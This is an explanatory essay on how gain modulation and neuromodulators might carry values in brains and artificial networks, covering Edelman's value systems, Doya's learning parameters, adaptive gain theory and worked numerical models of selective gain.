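# Gain modulation and neuromodulation in artificial networks as carriers of values

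## What is gain modulation, and how could it carry values?

Gain modulation is a change in how strongly a neuron, or a unit in an artificial neural network, responds to its input. In brains, a few chemicals called neuromodulators, including dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine, change gain over wide areas at once. Some neuroscientists have held that these chemicals' signals carry an animal's values. Artificial networks have similar mechanisms. Engineers build some of them in deliberately, and researchers discovered others when they changed a language model's behavior by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state.

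A network might have values without the stated goal that people usually imagine, such as a score to maximise or a written rule to obey. It might favour some outcomes only because it responds more strongly to some things than to others. For example, two delivery robots might both slow down near children. The first has a rule that penalises every fast pass within two metres of a child, and its planner picks the route with the lowest total penalty. The second has no such rule, but its circuits amplify any signal from a child-shaped object threefold, enough to outweigh the signals that favour speed. A bystander could not tell the robots apart, but they may differ in how well the good behaviour survives later training, how easily an inspector can find what produces it, and how much work a saboteur needs to undo it.

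### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a response function to produce one output number. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay the same from one network input to another, while the activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way, change with the input.

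Training sets the weights. An algorithm measures the error of the network's output (the loss), calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. People specify how models learn, not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The loss therefore need not appear anywhere inside the finished network, and no one has assigned a place to whatever values it ends up with.

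Most language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing such internal structure, writes the work of one layer as two additions:

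x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block applies ordinary units to each token separately. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an early change can affect every later layer.

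Researchers often treat a property of the text or of the model's state as a direction in this space. They measure how far the activations point along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A simple measurement of this kind is called a probe. They can also push the activations along the direction by adding a multiple of it to the stream.

### Gain

Gain is the slope of a unit's response, or how much the output changes when the input changes by a little. A common model of the response is the logistic curve,

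f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gx)),

where x is the unit's summed input and g sets the steepness. Suppose the unit receives +1 when some feature is present and −1 when it is absent. The table gives its output in both cases, first at two settings of g and then with a constant of 1 added to the input.

| Setting | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = +1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | about 0.46 |
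| g = 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | about 0.91 |
| g = 1, input raised by 1 | 0.500 | 0.881 | about 0.38 |

Higher gain moves the two outputs further apart, so the unit distinguishes the two cases almost as sharply as it can. The added constant raises both outputs but here brings them closer together, so the unit becomes no better at distinguishing the cases.

Adding a constant to a unit's input leaves its sensitivity unchanged if the response is a straight line, but can change it if the response is a curve. The slope of the logistic at any point is g·f(1 − f), where g is the gain and f is the unit's output. With g = 1, the slope is 0.25 in the middle of the curve but only about 0.10 at x = 2. A constant that moves the unit from the middle to x = 2 therefore cuts its sensitivity by more than half, although g has not changed. Shine, Müller and Breakspear make the same point about living neurons in *Computational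 models link cellular mechanisms of neuromodulation to large-scale neural dynamics* (2021), where the effect of one incoming pulse depends on what else is arriving at the time. Steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations, may likewise change the slope of responses later in the network.

Experimenters can distinguish an added constant from a multiplied response in real neurons. *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing* recorded neurons with and without a drug that boosted one type of acetylcholine receptor. The experimenters plotted each neuron's response with the drug against its response without it, at every stimulus strength, and fitted a line. An added constant would raise the line's intercept, while a multiplied response would give a slope above 1. The slope averaged 2.05 and exceeded 1 in 91% of the neurons.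 When the experimenters inhibited the receptor instead, the slope averaged 0.78. The intercept did not shift systematically in either condition, so the effect was close to pure multiplication.

The effect of a gain change on behaviour depends on the network around the unit. Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990), in *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, proved that raising a single unit's gain does not improve how well its output separates signal from noise, provided the decision threshold is optimal. The response function maps each input to one output, and stretching the outputs does not change how much signal and noise overlap. In a chain of units, higher gain does improve detection, because noise added at the second unit obscures less of the difference between outputs that the first unit has already spread apart.

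They then trained a small network to report when two successive letters matched. Raising the gain of all its intermediate and output units from 1.0 to 1.1 cut the share of missed targets from 13.0% to 6.6%, while the rate of false alarms barely changed. People who took the stimulant methylphenidate had improved by a similar amount, from 11.7% to 5.5%. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also expected high gain to have drawbacks. It may make responses stereotyped, and it can wipe out a weak signal early on that later layers would otherwise have amplified.

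That simulation used uniform gain, which applies the same factor to every unit concerned. Selective gain applies different factors to different units or signals, so it can change which signal is stronger, something uniform gain cannot do in the simplest case. If a signal for speed has strength 2 and a signal for caution has strength 1, tripling both gives 6 and 3, which leaves speed stronger, while tripling only caution gives 2 and 3, which makes caution stronger.

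Selective changes in gain can change which function a network computes, even when its weights stay fixed. Wybo, Tsai and colleagues (2023) show this in *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways*. Their units follow y = σ(g·wx + b), where σ is the response function, g the gain, w the weights and b a constant that moves the threshold. They trained networks with a single set of weights on 48 classification tasks and gave each unit a separate gain for each task. The networks solved all 48 tasks, switching between them through the gains alone.

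### Neuromodulators in the brain

Shine and colleagues define neuromodulation as a set of cellular processes that change a neuron's properties without necessarily making it fire. A modulatory signal changes how a neuron responds to other signals, whereas an ordinary excitatory signal pushes it towards firing.

The cells that release the four main neuromodulators sit in small clusters deep in the brain. Dopamine comes from two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, serotonin from the raphe nuclei of the brainstem, noradrenaline mostly from a brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus, and acetylcholine from the basal forebrain and parts of the brainstem. Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, put these clusters at thousands of neurons in rodents and tens of thousands in humans. *The locus coeruleus at the crossroads of inflammation and neurodegeneration*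 (2026) reports 45,000 to 60,000 cells in the human locus coeruleus, with fibres that run throughout the brain and spinal cord.

This arrangement suits a signal about the state of the whole animal. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) says such a signal changes the conditions under which the brain handles later information, including which responses take priority. Priorities are close to what people mean by values, and drugs can shift them. Avery and Krichmar cite an experiment in which a drug that enhances serotonin made people more averse to harm, while levodopa, which enhances dopamine, made them less altruistic.

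An older view leaves less room for modulation to carry values. *Computational Models of Neuromodulation* (Fellous and Linster, 1998) treated modulators as slow, diffuse parameters that are not specific to any neuron. In this scheme, a modulator changes how a network achieves its function but not the function itself. It could make an animal faster or more alert but would not change what the animal pursues. The networks of Wybo and colleagues did change function, because their gains were specific to each unit. Whether modulation could carry values in the brain therefore depends a good deal on how uniform it is there.

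Receptors are the first reason to doubt that it is uniform. A neuromodulator acts only through the receptors on the receiving cell, and these differ. At low concentrations noradrenaline mainly activates one class of receptor, and at higher ones it also activates another with different effects inside the cell. Shine and colleagues link this competition to the familiar pattern in which performance is best at middling arousal and worse on either side. Dopamine receptors are plentiful in the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure involved in choosing actions, while some serotonin receptors are more common in sensory regions. A simple way to write this down is to give unit i the gain

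g_i = 1 + r_i·m,

where m is the level of the chemical and r_i the sensitivity of that unit. Everyone receives the same m. With m = 1, a unit with r = 2 triples its response, a unit with r = 0 carries on as before, and a unit with r = −0.5 responds half as strongly. One broadcast produces selective gain, and the selection lies in the receivers.

The broadcast also looks less diffuse than it once did. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, counted about 1,500 noradrenaline neurons in the mouse locus coeruleus and traced every branch of 132 such cells, which had an average of 34 centimetres of fibre each. Together the fibres reached nearly the whole nervous system, but each neuron's fibres were mostly in one part of it. Cells in the upper part of the nucleus supplied the forebrain, and cells in the lower part supplied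 the hindbrain and spinal cord. Cells that project to the cortex responded to errors in reward prediction, whereas lower cells had higher background activity when the mice ignored a cue.

*Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling* (Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in cultured mouse neurons, only about a third of the swellings along dopamine fibres released dopamine, and that those were the ones lying against another neuron.

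This evidence does not rule out a broad signal. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* (2021) recounts that some earlier tracing studies of noradrenaline neurons found separate channels, while others found wide branching. *Cholinergic and noradrenergic axonal activity contains a behavioral-state signal* (2023) reports activity that tracks the animal's state synchronously across much of the cortex. The complete tracings by Su and colleagues fit both findings fairly well, because each fibre spread through large volumes of its own region with no clear preference for particular targets. The system is probably better modelled as several regional broadcasts, each affecting different cells differently, than as one general broadcast.

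### Changing a response and changing what is learned

A modulator can change how a network responds until the chemical clears. It can also change what the network learns, and this effect remains after the chemical is gone because the connections have changed.

Fellous and Linster set out a model of the learning effect that Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski published in 1996. The change in connection i is

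Δw_i = η·x_i·δ, with δ = r(t) + V(t) − V(t−1).

Here η is a learning rate, x_i the activity at connection i, r the reward that has just arrived, V the reward the animal expects from a given moment on, and δ the dopamine signal. (Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, calls V "value", but not in the moral or everyday sense.) An unexpected reward of 1 gives δ = 1, and active connections grow. If the animal fully expected the same reward and expects nothing after it, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and learning stops. Because δ has no index i, every connection receives the same signal.

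Kenji Doya extended the scheme to other chemicals. As Avery and Krichmar describe it, serotonin sets how much a delayed reward counts and acetylcholine sets the speed of learning. Later models attribute the speed of learning to serotonin or noradrenaline instead, so these assignments are still hypotheses. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, stress that several neuromodulators are involved in a single task. Dopamine also does more than support learning. Avery and Krichmar note that animals without it mainly have trouble performing tasks, while their learning stays intact.

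A single gain can also produce both effects. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) expresses the effective weight of a connection as W = g·w, where g is the gain and w is the stored weight. The gradient for the stored weight therefore also contains the factor g. If the gain doubles from 1 to 2, a training step changes the stored weight twice as much for the same error signal. The gain multiplies that change again when the network responds, so the effective weight changes four times as much. When the gain returns to 1, the change in the stored weight remains, at twice its ordinary size, so a temporary state can leave a lasting disposition.

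### Values, explicit objectives and three comparisons

A value here is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or conduct over others, so a burst of noradrenaline that ends within a second is not a value. Modulation could carry a value through a lasting pattern of sensitivities, like the r_i above, or through a modulatory signal that the same kind of situation reliably triggers.

An explicit objective is a goal expressed separately in a form that people can read, such as a reward function or a written instruction to a language model. A reward function shapes the weights during training and may be absent from the finished network. An instruction is part of the input and affects behavior only through the activations it causes. This blurs the contrast with modulation, because an instruction such as "be cautious" may work by changing how strongly the model responds to signs of danger. The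 remaining difference is that a person can read the instruction, although the model may not follow it.

To compare the two ways of carrying a value, we need two systems with similar abilities that behave alike at the start, as the delivery robots do.

One system is more stable than another if its behaviour changes less under the same disturbance. An experimenter could fine-tune both systems on the same unrelated examples, or expose them to the same long series of unfamiliar situations, and count how often each still makes the favoured choice. Suppose two robots each slowed for children in 95% of encounters before the disturbance, and afterwards one slowed in 90% and the other in 60%. The first is more stable against that disturbance, though it may be less stable against another.

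A value is "harder to inspect" if an inspector with the same budget and access identifies it less accurately, or is less accurate at predicting the network's behavior in situations outside the inspection. The access may be to outputs alone or to activations and weights as well. Finding the text of an objective is of little use if the text predicts behavior poorly. Detecting a property with a probe can be similarly uninformative, because activations can contain information that has no effect on what the network does.

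"Harder to subvert" assumes an opponent who chooses the disturbance in order to change the conduct. The natural measure is the least effort needed to change the conduct while leaving the system's other abilities intact. This effort can be measured by the number of fine-tuning examples, the size of a vector added to the activations, or the number of attempts at a misleading prompt. Stability under ordinary disturbance does not guarantee this kind of resistance. The second robot might keep its caution through months of retraining on new streets but lose it at once if someone finds the amplifier and turns it down.

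## Why did neuroscientists say that diffuse brain signals carry values?

The idea comes mainly from Gerald Edelman, a biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on antibodies and later turned to the brain. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) observed that individual brains differ in their fine wiring far more than an engineered machine could tolerate, and that the world does not reach a newborn animal already divided into objects. Edelman concluded that a brain must generate many variant circuits and strengthen those that happen to produce useful behaviour, rather than follow instructions as a computer does.

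This kind of selection needs a criterion. An animal that reaches for a fruit in twenty different ways has to register which attempt succeeded before it can strengthen the circuits behind it. Edelman held that evolution supplies the basic criteria, which he called "values", and that value systems are the brain structures that apply them. In *The idea of value*, a 2005 Web of Stories interview, he counted about six value systems and identified them with the diffuse neuromodulatory systems. One is the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline all over the brain "through a leaky hose".

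In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) explained that diffuse neuromodulatory systems are suited to carrying values because they reach wide areas of the brain, affect learning, and respond to cues that mattered in evolution. Values in this sense are much simpler than honesty or kindness, and closer to "food is good" or "light on the centre of the eye is good".

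### A value system in a simulated animal

Edelman's group tested the idea in simulations. Darwin III was a stationary simulated animal with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. Objects of various shapes crossed its field of view, and random numbers drove both the objects and the animal's initial brain activity. The programmers specified the anatomy and a few values, including "seeing is better than not seeing", but not the behaviour. The network implemented this value by strengthening whichever connections had been active shortly before strong stimulation of the central retina.

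A simplified form of the rule resembles the dopamine rule from the previous section:

Δw_i = η·m·e_i,

where m is the strength of the broadcast value signal and e_i how active the connection has recently been. Suppose the eye turns left and an object lands in the centre of its view, so that m = 1. With η = 0.1, a connection that helped to drive the turn and has e = 0.8 grows by 0.08, while an idle connection with e = 0 stays as it was. The shared signal can teach something specific because recent activity marks the connections that deserve the credit.

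After enough experience, the eye tracked objects and the arm reached for them. The system also sorted 55 objects into two classes, separating striped, bumpy ones from the rest. No two copies behaved identically, but Edelman reports that they tended to converge on the behaviour their values favoured. Copies without the value networks did not converge. The group got similar results with Darwin IV, a simulated brain that controlled a real wheeled robot. The robot learned to collect blocks and sort them by how much light they reflected, using value signals received through a conductive snout. When the researchers cut the value circuits, it no longer did so.

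In Darwin III, the value "seeing is better than not seeing" consisted only of a link from the central retina to a signal that changed connections. The network contained no description of this goal and no measure of error from an outside observer, although the value looks like an explicit objective when a person writes it down.

### Innate and acquired value

Built-in criteria cannot cover everything an animal will meet. A bell has no value to a newborn dog, but it can gain some if food regularly follows it. Friston and colleagues set out to show how a stimulus could gain value if learning can change the inputs to a value system.

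Their simulated network had six main parts, which Wu lists in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling* by the brain regions they imitate. A visual area and an auditory area received stimuli and connected to the superior colliculus, which moved the eye. The lateral hypothalamus produced innate value signals and passed them to the central nucleus of the amygdala, where information about value converged. Signals from there drove a diffuse value system, which controlled learning elsewhere in the network.

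The visual area also had its own connection to the amygdala. At first, a visual stimulus had no effect on the value system. When the stimulus occurred together with an innate value signal, the connection grew stronger, until the stimulus alone could activate the value system. The stimulus had acquired value and could now reinforce other behaviour.

Friston and colleagues first trained the network to turn its eye towards a visual stimulus. They then used second-order conditioning, in which a new cue predicts an already valuable cue instead of a reward. The network learned to respond differently to different sounds without direct reward, and even under slight punishment. Units also came to respond more strongly to valuable cues than to others. The value signal had therefore produced a lasting selective gain like the second delivery robot's.

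The researchers also compared the intact network with one that had no connection from the visual area to the amygdala. Wu reports that the network without the connection still learned to move its eye, but more slowly. It could still learn because innate value signals reached the amygdala and the visual area could learn to drive the eye directly. Acquired value therefore helped with the basic task but was not required. Second-order learning should depend on acquired value much more, since a visual cue that cannot reach the value system cannot reinforce a response to a sound.

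Wu thinks the cut reduces speed but also removes a risk. An animal whose value system responds to its own predictions could feel relief each time it avoids a threat, and the relief would keep reinforcing the avoidance long after the last injury. This is Wu's own theory, argued largely from a thought experiment, and the prediction-error rule from the previous section gives some reason to doubt it. If an animal expects harm worth −1 and none comes, δ = 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. This positive signal reinforces the avoidance, but it also corrects the expectation of harm, so the fear that produced the relief should fade.

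In 2000, Sporns, Almássy and Edelman studied acquired value in a physical robot, Darwin V, whose value system could change with experience. This makes a system more adaptable, but the designers' original criteria no longer fully determine what it will come to favour.

### Doya's settings of a learner

Kenji Doya proposed a different role for the diffuse neuromodulatory systems, which was to adjust the settings of the brain's own learning algorithm. The motive, according to a project description from ATR, a Japanese research institute, was that most learning robots of the 1990s worked only in the laboratory, whereas even primitive animals adjust to unpredicted surroundings without a supervisor. Engineers had to choose the settings of a robot's learning algorithm by hand. Animals have no one to do this for them, so the brain presumably has some means of adjusting its own.

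In 2002 Doya matched the four main neuromodulators to four quantities in reinforcement learning. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, and *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) both describe the scheme.

| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Strengthens whatever led to the better-than-expected result |
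| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Makes distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Makes choices less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, η | Makes new experience displace old experience faster |

The reward prediction error is the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. Once future rewards count for less than present ones, the formula becomes

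δ = r(t) + γ·V(t) − V(t−1),

where r is the reward and V the expected reward, as before. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full size. Suppose an animal can have 3 berries now or 10 berries in three steps. With γ = 0.9, the later berries are worth 7.29 and the animal waits. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only 1.25 and it takes the 3.

The inverse temperature β governs how reliably the animal picks the action with the higher expected reward. For two actions A and B, the probability of choosing A is

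P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B))),

where Q is the expected reward of each action. This is the logistic curve from the previous section with β as its gain. If A is better by 1, the animal chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 it chooses at random. Raising β never makes the worse action the more likely one.

The learning rate sets how far one new experience moves an estimate. If the old estimate is 0 and the new result is 1, a rate of 0.5 moves the estimate to 0.5 and a rate of 0.1 moves it to 0.1. To average over about N past experiences, a learner needs a rate of roughly 1/N.

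Three of the four quantities are therefore settings of a learner, not goals. Two animals could have the same patience, randomness and speed of learning while one pursues nuts and the other fish. The discount factor comes closest to a value in the ordinary sense, because it can reverse a choice between a small early reward and a large late one, but it does not specify what counts as a reward. Dopamine, unlike the other three, carries an assessment of events, but the brain has to compute r and V first.

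The evidence is stronger for some pairings than for others. Lee and colleagues consider the link between dopamine and prediction error the best established. For serotonin, OIST cites experiments in which neurons of the dorsal raphe nucleus fired more while rats waited for food or water, and others in which activating these neurons made animals wait longer. But the same neurons also seem to matter when an animal must switch its choice. Lee and colleagues found no theory of what controls serotonin that was widely enough accepted to build on.

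A competing proposal by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan connects acetylcholine and noradrenaline to two kinds of uncertainty. They proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, such as the ordinary variation in London's temperature within a season, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, such as temperatures so odd that the climate must have changed. Lee and colleagues combined this proposal with Doya's in an artificial agent that chooses repeatedly among options with changing payouts. The agent uses its own uncertainty to set its learning rate and how randomly it chooses. These settings affect how it looks for high payouts, but the task determines the payouts.

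### Adaptive gain theory

Doya's scheme does not explain how a chemical that changes the gain of neurons could affect an animal's choices. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005) proposed an answer for noradrenaline (norepinephrine) in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*. In their adaptive gain theory, the locus coeruleus raises gain in brief bursts to help with the present task, and raises it persistently when the task is no longer rewarding.

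The theory rests largely on recordings from monkeys. The animals earned juice by releasing a lever when they saw a target, such as a vertical bar of light, and holding on when they saw a distractor. Targets appeared in 20% of trials. While a monkey performed well, its locus coeruleus neurons fired at a moderate background rate and burst about 100 milliseconds after a target. The monkey released the lever about 200 milliseconds after the burst. An impulse takes only 60 to 70 milliseconds to travel from the locus coeruleus to the frontal cortex, so noradrenaline could arrive in time to affect that response.

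At other times the background rate rose and the bursts shrank or vanished. The monkeys then made more false alarms and were worse at telling targets from distractors. Preliminary evidence from drug experiments suggested that this firing pattern helped cause the errors. In one unusually distractible monkey, clonidine infused into the locus coeruleus lowered the background rate, strengthened the bursts and reduced errors. Pilocarpine, which raises the background rate, had the opposite effect in monkeys that had been performing without errors.

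Suppose the animal releases the lever when one unit's output exceeds 0.9, and the units that identify the target send that unit an input of +1. At a gain of 1, its output is 0.73 and the animal doesn't respond. If a burst triples the gain, the output rises to 0.95 and the animal releases the lever. The burst also lowers the output of any unit with a negative input. It raises the gain equally throughout the network, but because it comes just after the network has identified something, it makes the whole network settle on what it identified.

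A persistent rise in gain lacks this timing, so it also amplifies irrelevant signals and noise. That hurts performance on the current task but may help an animal find a better one. Lee and colleagues therefore link a high background level of noradrenaline to more random choice, whereas Doya, who relied on the bursts, linked noradrenaline to less random choice.

Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortices evaluate whether a task is still worthwhile. These two frontal areas send strong connections to the locus coeruleus and seem to track rewards and drawbacks. On their account, the locus coeruleus responds to this evaluation by changing gain across the brain.

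### Byrnes's rival account

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also separates the evaluation from the system that responds to it, but places the source of all motivation much lower in the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate, and they send the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

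Squirrels and humans may have broadly similar learning algorithms in their cortex, but they learn to do different things. Byrnes's simplified explanation is that a squirrel's innate circuits reward burying nuts, while human circuits reward social standing. A specific ambition, such as getting out of debt, then develops as innate drives interact with learned concepts.

Byrnes bases his argument for innate circuits on a limit to what genes can specify. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Genes cannot connect this escape reaction to the bird-detecting cells of the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories during life and no one could know beforehand which cells will represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own simple senses. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem.

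The same argument makes human values hard to explain. If innate circuits have no access to learned concepts such as debt or fairness, it is unclear how they could reward fair conduct. Byrnes accepts that each such case needs its own explanation and regards the social instincts as a hard one. He cites capable people who understand ethics but do not care about it as evidence that drives are separate from intelligence. These people show that understanding a value differs from holding it, but not that the difference lies in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

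Byrnes and Edelman disagree less than they first appear to. In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), Edelman named the hypothalamus and various midbrain nuclei among the brain's "value laden" structures. The cells that release dopamine and noradrenaline also lie within Byrnes's steering subsystem. The two disagree about which part to call the value. In a later interview, Edelman gave that name to the broadcasting systems, while Byrnes emphasises the circuits that determine when those systems broadcast a reward.

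### Holding a value and delivering one

A part of the brain holds a value if its own structure determines which outcomes the animal favours, and delivers a value if it passes on a judgement made elsewhere. Removing the part cannot show which of these it does, because behaviour that depends on the value would fail in either case. The failure of Darwin III without its value networks therefore shows that it needed them, but does not show that the broadcast held the value.

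A better test is to change the input to the broadcast. Suppose someone rewired Darwin III so that stimulation at the edge of the retina, not the centre, triggered the value signal. The broadcast and the learning rule would be the same, but the eye would learn to move so that objects fell at the edge of its view, so the value was in the link between the retina and the broadcast.

The monkey recordings come close to this test. When the experimenters swapped target and distractor, the locus coeruleus neurons soon burst for the new target and stopped bursting for the old one, before the monkeys' behaviour had settled. The neurons also burst in much the same way whether the reward was water or either of two juices. The bursts followed whatever currently mattered, which suggests that they carried a judgement about what mattered.

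Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, object to the idea that any separate part of the brain could judge what is good. They used simulated evolution to produce a two-wheeled robot that drove towards lights and estimated how well it was doing. The neuron that produced the estimate had an output of about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected light, 0.5 when both did, and 0 otherwise. This strange rule gave very accurate estimates because the robot circled each light anticlockwise once it arrived, which kept the light on its left.

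Rohde and Di Paolo then let the estimate guide further changes to the connections between sensors and motors. The robot quickly got worse at seeking light, and after 50 generations it was avoiding light. Its movements had changed slightly, so light on the left no longer indicated success, but the estimator kept rewarding light on the left. They call this "semantic drift".

The experiment shows that a signal can track success without holding a value, because its meaning may depend on how the rest of the system behaves. It does not show that every value system would fail in this way. The robot's estimator had evolved only to report success, not to guide learning. Darwin III's detector was more reliable, because an object at the centre of the retina is in view whichever movement brought it there. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that value systems can work if their meaning is fixed in advance, but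 they think such systems could not produce new values. Acquired value partly answers this objection, because it lets neutral cues become valuable, but only through association with something that already has value.

The broadcast also does a little more than transmit values. In the 1994 network, the learned connection from the visual area to the amygdala, which was an input to the value system, held the acquired value. Differences in receptors can also make the broadcast selective, which may be how the serotonin drug in the previous section made people more averse to harm. The serotonin level alone would not specify harm as the thing to avoid. But a steady level and the pattern of receptors could together help to hold that value, because changing either one would change what the person favours.

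## Can a gain setting do the work of an explicit objective?

In a simple model of choice, it can. Suppose a system scores each option on several considerations, multiplies each score by a gain and adds up the results. It then chooses option a with probability proportional to

exp(β·Σ g_i·r_i(a)),

where r_i(a) is the option's score on consideration i, g_i the selective gain on that consideration, and β a uniform gain on the whole sum. Say the system has two drafts of an answer. Draft A sounds complete but hides a gap in the evidence, so it scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on honesty. Draft B admits the gap and stops there, so it scores 0 on helpfulness and 1.5 on honesty.

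| Setting | Total for A | Total for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gains at 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| β raised to 4 | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| Gain on honesty raised to 2 | 2 | 3 | 27% |

Raising β to 4 widens the gap between the totals from 0.5 to 2, so the system chooses A more consistently, but the ranking stays the same. In this model, uniform gain, like Doya's inverse temperature, sets only how consistently the system acts on a preference it already has. Doubling the gain on honesty raises only B's total and reverses the ranking. B ranks first once that gain exceeds 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

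An engineer could get the same result with an explicit objective to maximise helpfulness plus twice honesty. Both systems would compute the same totals and make each choice with the same probability, so selective gain here is mathematically a reweighted objective. *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals learn about several kinds of reward, likewise defines total reward as a sum of component rewards, each multiplied by the current strength of a drive.

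Choices don't reveal the individual gains either, because only the products β·g_i affect behaviour. A system with β = 4 and selective gains of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and selective gains of 4. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* warns psychologists about this ambiguity, since a higher value for the chosen option and a higher temperature (a lower β) can cancel out.

A positive gain cannot turn a negative score into a positive one. This limit became a problem for models of motivation after an experiment in which rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. They avoided the lever until the experimenters gave them drugs that mimic the hormones of salt hunger. The rats then approached it almost as readily as a lever linked to sugar, although they had never tasted the salty water in that state. If the lever had a single score of −2, any positive gain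 would have left it repellent. An earlier model dealt with this by multiplying the scores of pleasant things and adding to the scores of unpleasant ones.

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, kept the multiplication but gave each drink two scores. In their example, a moderately salty drink scores 0.5 for meeting the need for salt and 0 for the danger of too much. A very salty drink scores 1 and −1. The gain on danger stays at 2. With a gain of 1 on the need for salt, the totals are 0.5 and −1, so the rat avoids the saltier drink. With a gain of 3, they are 1.5 and 1, so the saltier drink becomes attractive but remains second best. Changing the gain can therefore turn aversion into attraction if the animal represents a thing's good and bad sides separately.

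### When uniform gain changes the preference

The uniform gain in the table acts on finished totals. In a neural network, gain usually acts earlier, on units whose output levels off as their input grows. The function tanh, which rises from 0 towards a maximum of 1 for positive inputs, is a common model of such a unit. Suppose option A depends on a unit with a strong input of 1 and an output weight of 1.5, while option B depends on a unit with a weak input of 0.5 and an output weight of 2. With the same gain g on both units, the scores are

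A = 1.5·tanh(g) and B = 2·tanh(0.5g).

At a gain of g = 1, A leads B by 1.14 to 0.92. B overtakes A at a gain of about 1.76 and leads by 1.81 to 1.49 at g = 3.

At low gain, each unit's output is roughly proportional to its input, so A leads because its input is stronger. At high gain, both units approach their maximum output, and B leads because its output weight is larger. If A is an obvious convenience and B a faint sign of serious harm, high gain makes the system treat the faint sign almost as if it were clear. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the two output weights were swapped, A would lead at every gain.

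Uniform gain can also change a preference if it acts while the system is weighting the evidence. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* models a person who has six cues with reliabilities between 0.6 and 0.706. A single gain controls how strongly the weights favour the more reliable cues. At a gain of 1, the cues get nearly equal weights of 16% to 18%. At a gain of 35, the best cue gets 50.1% and the worst 1.2%. If the best cue supported one option and the other five supported another, the first option would lose heavily at the low gain but narrowly win at the high one.

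A broadcast that reaches every unit equally can therefore change what a system prefers. The older view that neuromodulators leave a network's function unchanged holds only if the gain acts after the system has weighed all the considerations. A reweighted objective is also a poor description of these cases, because the effective weight of each consideration depends on the current strength of its signal.

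### What gain cannot supply

A gain setting can only scale signals that a network already computes. If no unit responds to signs of dishonesty, every option scores 0 on honesty, and a hundredfold gain leaves the score at 0. An explicit objective can include a consideration that the system doesn't yet represent, although the system would still have to learn to recognise it. This limit may matter less for large language models, which already represent many concepts, including some human values.

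Köksal-Ersöz, Chossat and Lavigne (2025), in *Gain modulation of probabilistic selection without synaptic relearning*, show both how much gain can do and its limits. They simulated a network whose units stand for successive goals along a path that forks into two branches. The connection into branch 1 was 10% stronger, so the network normally favoured that branch. When the network was punished on that branch, the model lowered the gain of the units active at that moment without changing the learned connections.

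After a 10% cut in gain, the network took branch 1 in 65% of trials and branch 2 in 20%. After a 50% cut the figures were 41% and 39%, and after a severe cut they were 0% and 64%. In the remaining trials it took neither branch. The change took effect at once, which is useful if a second mistake could be fatal. But earlier learning had stored both branches in the connections, and no change of gain could have sent the network down a third branch it had never learned.

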